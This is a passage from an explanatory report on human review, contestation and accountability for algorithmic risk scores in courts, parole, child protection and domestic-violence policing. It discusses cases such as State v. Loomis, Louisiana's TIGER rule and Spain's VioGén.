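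Green proposes requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A county could gather some of that evidence by giving its staff past cases with some of the scores altered and checking whether they notice. Douglas County's four-week trial helped it choose when to show teams the score, but did not test whether the teams could recognise a wrong score.

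The evidence for the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is weaker for officials than for lay volunteers. Allegheny County's staff often corrected for scores that were too low, a few of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, and the teams in Grimon and Mills' trial appeared to protect children better when they could see a score.

These findings weaken Green's general pessimism more than they weaken his proposal. Oversight seems to work in some places and fail in others, so an agency that cites human review as its protection against errors should have to show that its own reviewers do protect against them.

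Approving a tool before use can't catch every fault that appears once it is running. In Allegheny County, an automatic rule would have applied the wrong scores to every family until someone repaired the software.

There are also reasons other than better predictions to keep a human decision-maker. A judge at sentencing has to decide what an offender deserves, and a hotline worker has to decide whether an allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation. A risk score does not measure either of these. A person can also change the decision after hearing an explanation that the instrument's designers did not anticipate.

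Those reasons support giving the reviewer real discretion, the full file and time to read it, but they do not show that the reviewer will catch the score's mistakes, which has to be tested. Green's proposal is compatible with keeping people in charge, because an agency that fails to justify an algorithm can have its staff decide without it.

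## How can the person scored challenge the result?

The person scored often knows things that no reviewer can find in the file, such as what really happened in an old case. Contestation, in which that person challenges the score, its inputs or the decision based on it, can therefore catch mistakes that reviewers miss. Its success depends largely on what the court or agency is willing to reveal.

### Four kinds of challenge

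Someone who says that a score is wrong could mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Information needed | What changes if the claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| An input is false | The inputs used and the original records | This person's score |
| The instrument is invalid or biased | How the instrument works, and outcomes for many people in different groups | Everyone's scores, or whether the agency uses the instrument at all |
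| The score does not fit this person | Which facts the instrument counted and which it left out | How much weight the reviewer gives the score |
| The decision is wrong even if the score is right | The reviewer's reasons, including the part the score played | The decision, while the score stands |

Suppose a risk instrument adds three points for a burglary and one for a trespass, and flags anyone who scores six or more. A clerk records a man's old conviction for trespass as a burglary. The man scores seven instead of five, so he is flagged only because of the clerk's mistake.

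To challenge the input, he has to find out that the instrument counted a burglary, then obtain the court record that shows a trespass. He also needs to know the points to prove that the error mattered. If his total had been nine, the correction would have left him with seven and still flagged, and a judge could reasonably have called the mistake harmless.

One false entry is almost no evidence against the instrument. But if the clerk's software had recorded every trespass from the 1990s as a burglary, many people's scores would be too high. If police had arrested one racial group for trespass more often than others, the error would affect that group most. The man could prove this only with other people's records, which a single defendant rarely has.

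Correcting a defendant's record might take months, which is too long if his hearing is tomorrow. He could still tell the judge that the "burglary" on his record was a night he spent in an empty building when he was homeless, and that he now has a home. This is a "broken leg" argument, one that points to a fact the score doesn't account for, and it works only if the judge is free to depart from the score. In Louisiana, prisoners need a low-risk score to be considered for parole, so the board could not act on such an argument from a prisoner with a higher score.

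Finally, he could accept the seven points and argue about the consequences. Jail may be too harsh for what he has done this time, or regular supervision may be enough to control the risk. He can't tell whether to argue about the score or something else if the judge never explains how the score affected the decision.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on these questions is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high-risk on all three of the tool's scales.

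The same report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis's sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the judge's use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

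Loomis's main complaint was that he couldn't check the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 1977, the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found Loomis's case different because he had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times he had been arrested before (12). He could check each answer and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

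Checking the listed questions and answers would have let Loomis find a false input, but not test the instrument itself. The list may also have been incomplete. Its questions were about fixed facts such as past arrests, but according to Northpointe's guide, the scores also made limited use of facts that can change, such as substance abuse.

Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court accepted the score as one factor among several. It expected judges to use their discretion, much as the department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

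A judge who predicts from experience also compares the defendant with other people, so a score's use of group data is by itself a weak ground for challenging it. Whether the comparison group resembles the defendant matters more, and in 2016 Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of how well COMPAS worked on Wisconsin's population.

Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. He claimed that it treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men and women with other women. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. The court did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment, because Loomis had not made that claim.

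Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that Loomis would not be challenging the sentence if the judge had never referred to COMPAS.

### What the court required

The court upheld the sentence 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), but it restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

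Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that

- the maker has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high-risk
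- no study has yet confirmed the tool's accuracy for Wisconsin's population
- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, rather than judges for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to divert someone from prison but may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison, and for an offender on the borderline these are the same decision.

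Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a separate opinion to clarify the ruling, saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to tell from a transcript which of the two a judge had done.

Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. This may well be true, since Loomis had a long record and the judge found the state's account of the shooting more credible. But the experiments on anchoring suggest that people cannot easily stop a number from influencing them once they have seen it, so a judge's assurance is weak evidence. If courts accept it, few defendants will be able to prove that a score affected their sentence.

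### Can a warning replace access to the method?

Critics of the ruling object that a warning does not replace knowing how the score works. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect due process rights. The warnings give a judge some reason to doubt every COMPAS score, but no way to tell which scores are wrong or by how much. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate minority offenders' risk still does not know whether to treat a Black defendant's 9 as a 7 or accept it. In the earlier experiment, such a warning did not significantly improve accuracy.

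A defence expert who had the formula could correct a false entry and recalculate the score, or work out how many points came from arrests that never led to a conviction.

The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused over Abrahamson's dissent, even though the court's opinion drew on the company's publications. Abrahamson would have required judges who consider a score to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

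Even with access to the formula, the person scored could not tell from its weights how often the predictions come true. That takes data on what happened to many people after they were scored, which a state can collect and publish without disclosing the formula. A good Wisconsin study might have helped Loomis's arguments about accuracy more than Northpointe's code would have.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin but does not bind courts in other states. That year, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation was entitled to see his complete LSI-R assessment, not just a summary. The Kansas ruling protects a person's ability to check the inputs, which Loomis could already do.

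A federal court in Texas went further in 2017, in a case about performance scores that Houston's school district could use to dismiss teachers. It allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they could not verify their scores without the scoring company's secret formulas and code. The reasoning would have helped Loomis, but courts may not extend it to sentencing, where procedures are looser. In Wisconsin, for example, the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the state's Supreme Court did not consider whether COMPAS was reliable enough to be admitted at a trial.

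### The right to an explanation in Europe

European courts have taken a middle course between making companies publish their formulas and accepting their claims that the formulas must stay secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

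Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check what the agency told her.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of which of her data the agency had used and how it had actually used them to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score the agency had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency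 would also have to explain the difference.

The explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The man in the earlier example might learn from such an explanation that his score would fall from seven to five, removing the flag, if his record showed a trespass instead of the burglary. He could then show that the false entry mattered, even if the instrument's other weights stayed secret. He would still not know how often the instrument's predictions are right.

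Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the formula, but someone independent of the company could examine it, whereas the Wisconsin justices had to rule on COMPAS without such an examination.

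The ruling applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22, as SCHUFA's scoring did, so a person whose case received meaningful human review may have no right to this explanation. A European defendant in Loomis's position also could not rely on the ruling directly, because the GDPR does not cover criminal cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, even when a human makes them. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as tools that predict reoffending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

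Article 86 of the EU AI Act would be most useful to someone who wants to argue that the decision was wrong even if the score was right. It would be less useful for challenging the scoring tool, since it does not mention validation data or error rates. It also gives no right to a new decision, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it. People probably can't use it until the Act's high-risk rules start in December 2027.

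### Obstacles in practice

A person can't challenge a score without knowing that it exists. Loomis found his score in a report that his lawyer also received, and CK knew that the phone company had refused her on credit grounds. A family under investigation after a hotline call may have no sign that it was scored. In Allegheny County, the investigator who visits the family does not see the score either, and so could not explain it if the parents asked.

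Time is another obstacle. Judges in many American courts receive a pretrial score at the first hearing after an arrest, when a defendant may have had only a few minutes with a lawyer. The lawyer may have time to mention a hospital stay that explains a missed court date, but not to obtain an old file from another county. Even people who win can wait years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the information she was owed, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. The CJEU did not rule until February 2025, and the case then still had to go back to a court in Vienna.

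Testing an instrument also takes expertise. Loomis had a lawyer and an expert witness, the psychologist David Thompson, who testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Most people scored by an agency have neither, and someone without a lawyer may not realise that proving an entry is false takes different evidence from proving the instrument is invalid.

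The person also cannot change many of the inputs. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the questions in Loomis's report counted arrests as well as returns to custody. If police arrested a man by mistake and released him the next day, he could not challenge the arrest as a false entry, because it did happen, and good behaviour would not remove it. He would have to persuade the judge that the score misrepresented him, which depends much more on the judge than correcting a clerical error does.

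Appeal rulings are a poor guide to how often challenges succeed, because very few disputes reach an appeal. An agency could learn much more by recording how many people it told about their scores, how many objected, on what grounds, and how many scores or decisions it changed. The number of objections alone would be misleading, because an agency that receives none may have accurate scores or may not have told anyone that the scores exist.

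### The review people want

People who challenge a decision usually want a human to hear them. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied how people affected by an algorithm judge different arrangements for human intervention. It was based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals.

The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Many thought a civil servant could correct the system's errors or consider circumstances it missed. One said that owners might lie but should still get "a chance to at least defend and argue". Nearly all of them also wanted to know the basis for the decision, including which rule they had supposedly broken, which they would need to know to challenge it. One doubted that a small flat and a neighbour's complaint proved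 anything.

Yurrita and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 223 participants each read about one version of the system. In some versions, the AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter. In others, it flagged the address and a civil servant evaluated the result before deciding. The versions also differed in whether the AI calculated a probability or applied fixed rules, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

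Participants rated the version with a civil servant as more capable, more benevolent and higher in integrity. They also rated it about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, and the statistical analysis suggested that this was because they saw the decision-maker as having more ability and integrity. But the average rating for benevolence was still negative with a civil servant, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without one.

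Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities had no significant effect on perceived integrity, despite what the owners had said in the interviews. This may be because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. The source of the data had no significant effect on its own either, although the two factors may have influenced each other.

Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between automated decisions and decisions with human involvement. In those studies, the human mainly supervised the AI, whereas here the civil servant made the final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this more active role and their different way of measuring perceptions may explain the different result. If the role matters, people may care more about whether a human can change the outcome than about whether one is present.

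The participants judged a story about somebody else's property, and the civil servant acted before the warning letter went out. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence of what people want from an appeal after a decision has gone against them. Someone who has just lost may care more about whether the reviewer is independent of the agency, which the experiment did not vary.

The experiment also did not measure whether the decisions were right, and perceived fairness is a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose the AI flags 100 addresses and 40 of the owners have done nothing wrong. A civil servant who approves every flag will send the same 40 mistaken warnings the AI would have sent alone, but people who know only that a civil servant decided may think the process much fairer. That impression could lead to fewer challenges, because an owner who believes somebody has already checked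 the evidence has less reason to ask for it.

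## Which arrangements keep someone answerable for the decision?

A person who challenges a risk score needs someone who can correct the decision and has a duty to explain it. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain a decision and, if it was wrong, correct it or face consequences. Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee this, because the reviewer may take the blame for mistakes that only the agency could have prevented, or may avoid blame by pointing to the score.

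### How responsibility gets lost

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming these people protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators' other readings suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission also emphasised human failures over faulty equipment. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the designers, managers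 and regulators had created the conditions for them. The managers had ignored a recurring fault and cut corners on valve tests.

A hotline screener in Allegheny County could have been in a similar position while the screening tool was displaying wrong scores. If the screener had closed a report because of a falsely low score and the child had then come to harm, the screener would have been the obvious person to blame. Some of that blame would have been fair, because the screener could have checked the family's records. But staff did not know about the fault and could not have repaired it.

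Reviewers can also avoid blame by following the score, as Albright suggested Kentucky's judges did. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) makes a similar argument about Spanish officials in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*. In his account, an official who contradicts a score has to justify doing so in writing and takes all the blame if things go badly, while one who follows a wrong score can call the result a statistical error. This is plausible, but he offers no new data on whom agencies punish.

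The two accounts are compatible, because the operators at Three Mile Island took the blame after overriding an automatic safety system. If overriding a score is usually riskier for the reviewer than following it, some reviewers will accept scores they doubt. Fear of blame can't be overwhelming everywhere, though, since Allegheny County screened out more than a third of the reports with a "mandatory" flag.

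People may feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with a group, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Chiang and colleagues found little evidence of this in their experiment, but the participants faced no real consequences.

Responsibility can also spread along a chain of officials. In Catalonia's prisons, software called RisCanvi rates each prisoner's risk of violence, escape and reoffending. A board of prison professionals often uses the ratings when it proposes leave or parole, and a judge then reviews the board's report. The judge can attribute the decision to the board, which can attribute it to the software. Martínez Cristóbal cites a 2024 audit in which RisCanvi's full assessment missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. He says judges defer to the ratings almost completely, but he doesn't measure how often judges depart from them.

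### A score the parole board cannot correct

In Louisiana, a risk score alone can prevent a prisoner from asking for parole. The news organisations ProPublica and Verite News investigated the rule in 2025. The state's TIGER score (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) was meant to help prisons match people with services such as addiction counselling and job training. In 2018, state officials began using it as one factor among many in parole decisions. Louisiana State University, which helped build TIGER, reported that a low score had helped one man win release after 44 years. Since August 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk score have been able to get a hearing.

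About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, although some would be ineligible for parole anyway. By mid-December 2024, the new rule had led to at least 70 hearings being cancelled. One was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. None of this counts towards his TIGER score, because most of the inputs are facts from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations.

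Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. The prison's warden praised his efforts, and a board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success does not prove that the board was good at spotting wrong scores, and some members had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. But the board could at least consider evidence that TIGER does not use.

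Supporters of the law argued that it would clear a backlog and let the board concentrate on the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Even if there were a backlog, it would be better to hear low-risk prisoners first than to refuse everyone else a hearing.

The legislature passed the rule, the governor signed it and the corrections department produces the scores, so all of them are answerable in principle. Voters can punish politicians for a bad rule, but that does not help a prisoner with a wrong score. The department declined ProPublica's interview requests, and the parole board can't explain the refusals because it doesn't make them. "Why have a parole board?" asked Keith Jones, a former board member. A court might intervene, since several legal scholars think the rule may violate the constitutional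 ban on increasing a punishment retroactively.

Because of selective labels, nobody will find out whether Alexander would have stayed out of trouble if released, but a parolee who commits a violent crime may be on the evening news.

Parole has become much rarer in Louisiana, but TIGER is only one cause. In a later analysis, ProPublica and Verite News found that the board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from 48% to 26%. At the old release rate, the board would have freed about 343 people in 714 hearings, so the drop in hearings explains most of the decline. The 2024 law also requires a unanimous vote and three years of clean conduct instead of one, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. The board's director says that a 2017 reform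 had temporarily increased the number of people eligible.

### A rating that police can only raise

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack a woman again after she has reported him for domestic violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the abuse, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and the software assigns a risk level based on a weighted sum of the answers.

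*Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), an order from Spain's interior ministry that took effect in June 2025, sets out the current rules. Each risk level comes with compulsory protection measures. Officers may raise the level if they notice signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but the rules do not provide for lowering it. A rating that is too high can still come down later, because police must repeat the assessment within 72 hours at extreme risk, a week at high risk and 30 days at medium risk.

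Both Louisiana and Spain let people correct a score only by treating someone as a higher risk. Louisiana's board can refuse to release a prisoner with a low score but cannot release one with a high score, so a false positive can keep someone in prison for years. In Spain, a false positive mainly means unnecessary protection for the woman and closer police control of the man until the next assessment. Police can correct a false negative immediately, which matters more because a woman's life may depend on it.

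Spanish police reportedly make little use of this power. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, says officers keep the automatic rating in 95% of cases, citing a 2014 study. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also traces the figure to a 2014 study, and Martínez Cristóbal's figure of 5% for changed ratings comes from Eticas. Officials gave a similar number in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the old finding. The 95% may therefore describe how police worked before the ministry revised the questionnaire in 2019 and the rules in 2025.

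A 95% agreement rate would not prove that officers accept ratings without thinking. Officers can't lower a rating they consider too high, so these cases are counted as agreement. If VioGén were right in 95% of cases, officers who corrected every error would still leave 95% of the ratings unchanged. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that researchers do not have good answers about how police and courts use the tool.

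VioGén seems to distinguish more dangerous from less dangerous cases. A 2017 study by its own team found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. But The Star reports that partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times found that 55 of the 98 victims covered by a judicial review had been rated negligible or low risk.

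That is 56% of the victims, but 87% of active cases had one of these two ratings in 2021, according to Eticas. The 13% of cases with higher ratings accounted for the other 44% of the killings. The comparison is rough, because the killings happened over many years and police protection may have saved some women with high ratings. It suggests that the ratings contain useful information, and that more than half of the killings occurred in cases the police had treated as less urgent.

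Eticas reports that VioGén's developers chose its risk thresholds partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them. A woman could therefore get a low rating partly because the police lack the staff to treat more cases as medium risk. The ministry should have to answer for that, because individual officers are not responsible for where the thresholds lie. The 2025 rules help a little by requiring officers who lack the means to carry out the compulsory measures to tell whoever can assign more resources and to record the problem in VioGén. The record could later show whether a failure lay with the officer or with the people who control the budget.

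Spain's National Court held the interior ministry itself liable in September 2020. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), a woman had reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as "no apreciado", the level below low, without further inquiry. The court found that the Guardia Civil had protected her poorly. Eticas says officers cannot lower a rating, so the rule may have been different then or poorly enforced. Del Pozo Pérez says the ruling was one reason police procedure later changed.

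The ministry has been less willing to let outsiders test VioGén. According to the BBC, it did not approve Eticas's 2018 proposal for a free, confidential audit. Eticas instead used public information and interviews with survivors. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the results because Eticas did not have VioGén's data. His objection is reasonable, but the ministry controls the data needed to check the results.

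A death in Benalmádena, reported by the BBC, shows how hard it can be to find one person to hold responsible. In January 2025, police recorded a woman named Lina as at medium risk, and a judge refused her request for a restraining order against her former partner. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested the former partner. A senior officer acknowledged that VioGén sometimes fails, but said that only the killer was guilty. People on social media attacked the judge. Neither response establishes whether the rating, the officer's acceptance of it or the judge's decision was a mistake, or whether all three were reasonable given what people knew at the time.

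In December 2026, Michigan is due to begin piloting software for prison classification, which is done by a panel of staff. Whether the panel will decide classifications depends on its powers. If members can reject the software's result and must sign the classification, they can answer for it. If they only check the inputs, whoever chose the software and its thresholds should be responsible for the result.

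### What reviewers should have to record

California's parole agents must give reasons when they depart from the recommended response to a violation, and Martínez Cristóbal says that Spanish police must also justify their changes. This makes following a score less work than overriding it. Asking for a short reason for either choice would remove that difference and give the person scored something specific to challenge. The reason would have to mention facts from the case, or busy staff could paste the same sentence into every file. The trials in Colorado and Wisconsin didn't test a rule like this, so support for it rests mainly on argument.

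The evidence is better for making reviewers record a judgment before they see the score, which slightly improved the accuracy of Green and Chen's volunteers. The record would also help establish responsibility. Suppose a screener writes "investigate", sees a score of 4 and then closes the report. If the score was wrong, the file shows that it probably changed the decision. The judge in Loomis's case could only say afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. But people may defend their first answer, as Douglas County's teams often did.

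When a group decides, the record should also include each member's view. The Colorado teams that Grimon and Mills studied had to decide unanimously while one member typed the notes, so a caseworker's doubts could easily be missing from the file. Louisiana's parole board votes are easier to trace. ProPublica could report that one member, Steve Prator, cast the only vote against releasing a man who had spent three decades in prison for robbery. Prator had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the crime. If the board had announced only a joint decision, the public could not have taken that into account.

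A parole board can record every vote and still use a poor voting rule. Suppose each of three members would vote to release a suitable prisoner 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority rule would release 90% of the suitable prisoners and 22% of the unsuitable ones. A unanimity rule would release 51% of the suitable prisoners and 3% of the unsuitable ones. Louisiana's lawmakers chose unanimity, so they share responsibility when a single vote keeps a suitable prisoner in prison.

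When a named person signs the decision, the person scored has someone to question. But a signatory who has to vouch for things they cannot inspect can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they could not control. A fairer arrangement would have the reviewer sign for reading the file and weighing the facts, and a senior official sign for the instrument, the threshold and the staffing. This would fit Green's proposal that agencies be required to show that their oversight works. The argument for this split is about fairness, and whether it improves decisions would need to be tested separately.

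Supervisor approval is common but often required only for overrides, so decisions that follow the score get no second opinion. The requirement may also discourage justified overrides, though Allegheny County had too few wrongly flagged cases to tell whether it did. Supervisors could also check a random sample of decisions that followed the score.

None of these rules will help much if reviewers don't have time to read the file. Allegheny County's screeners had more time for each report and seemed to do better than the western county's teams, but the two agencies differed in too many other ways to attribute this to time. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied on VioGén more when the pandemic increased their workload. That also suggests time matters, but it isn't a controlled test either.

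### Checking decisions against outcomes

Agencies can also audit decisions after the fact, but an audit of overrides alone would miss most errors. Suppose police accept 950 of the software's 1,000 ratings and raise the other 50. If 40% of the raised ratings and 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, the audit would cover 20 errors and miss 95, more than four-fifths of the total.

Outcomes can also mislead auditors. If an officer raises a woman's rating and nobody attacks her, the officer may have overestimated the danger, or the extra protection may have worked. Auditors therefore need to compare her with similar women whose ratings officers did not change. They could also ask experienced officers to assess a random sample of files without showing them the original rating or what happened later.

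Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges is the best example of an audit that measured skill, but it did not test whether giving judges the results would improve their later decisions.

### Paying people to think for themselves

A reviewer may follow a score simply because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. A rational person accepts an AI's answer if

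*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*),

where *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the cost of the person's effort, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. If *λ* is a tenth of *γ* + *β*, someone with a 69% chance of being right will accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time.

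The formula assumes that a mistake costs the same whether the person followed the AI or not. Blame can be added as an extra penalty, *δ*, for people who are wrong after rejecting the AI's answer. They will then accept it if

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − [*λ* + *δ*(1 − *P*<sub>H</sub>)] / (*γ* + *β*).

If *δ* is half of *γ* + *β*, the same person will accept an AI that is right only 44% of the time. A small difference in effort and a moderate fear of blame could therefore cause serious over-reliance, even without any bias in how people think.

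Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus could make up for the effort of solving a task without relying on AI. They gave 180 online workers five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third also earned three pence, but could get a six-pence bonus only for solving images themselves when the AI had low confidence.

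| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly. Part of this reduction was nominal, because some participants clicked "solve" to earn the bonus and then copied the AI's answer. Others who gave the same answer as the AI may have worked it out themselves.

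The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus produced a highly significant rise in accuracy of one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an effect that small would normally have a *t*-value of about 0.5, well below the usual cut-off of about 2, but they report 5.04. Their weighting of the data may have made the results look more precise than they were. By the same calculation, the larger gain on images where people usually beat the AI would also not be significant.

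A court or child-protection agency could not easily copy the bonus. Every image in the experiment had a known right answer, but no one can know whether detaining someone was right. A judge could therefore earn the bonus only by releasing someone who then stayed out of trouble, which would favour release regardless of risk. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that fixed salaries and slow outcomes would make such schemes harder to run. Giving reviewers more time for the cases where a score is least certain would be more practical, but their experiment didn't test that.

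### Comparing the arrangements

A second reader or an appeal panel is most useful if it forms its own view before seeing the first decision. Otherwise, both the score and a colleague's judgment can anchor its view. It also needs the power to correct the errors it finds. California's prison department lacks that power for CSRA scores, and an appeal panel with the same limit could only explain the errors.

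The table lists who should answer for an error under each arrangement, which may not be the person who gets the blame.

| Arrangement | Who has authority | What is known about accuracy | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | One official, who can depart from the score | Most bail judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm, but about 10% did better | The official for the judgment, and the agency for the instrument, threshold and working conditions |
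| Second reader | Both readers if they must agree, or the second if they can reverse the first | Two readers catch more false positives if both must confirm a flag, but miss more true ones, and shared errors reduce the benefit | Each reader for a separate, signed judgment |
| Team consensus | The whole team, so any member can block a decision | Lay groups followed wrong scores more often than individuals did, while one Colorado trial found signs that giving teams a score reduced injuries; neither shows that real teams beat individuals | The team, but often nobody in particular unless the file records each member's view |
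| Independent appeal panel | The panel, if it can change the score or the decision | Successful appeals reveal some errors, but not those of people who never appeal | The first decision-maker for the original error, and the panel for failing to correct it |
| Binding score | The lawmakers or agency that made the score binding | It depends on the instrument; following the algorithm would probably have reduced misconduct in the bail study, but would have applied every wrong score in Allegheny County | The lawmakers for the rule and the agency for the score, though in Louisiana the parole board cannot correct an individual's result |
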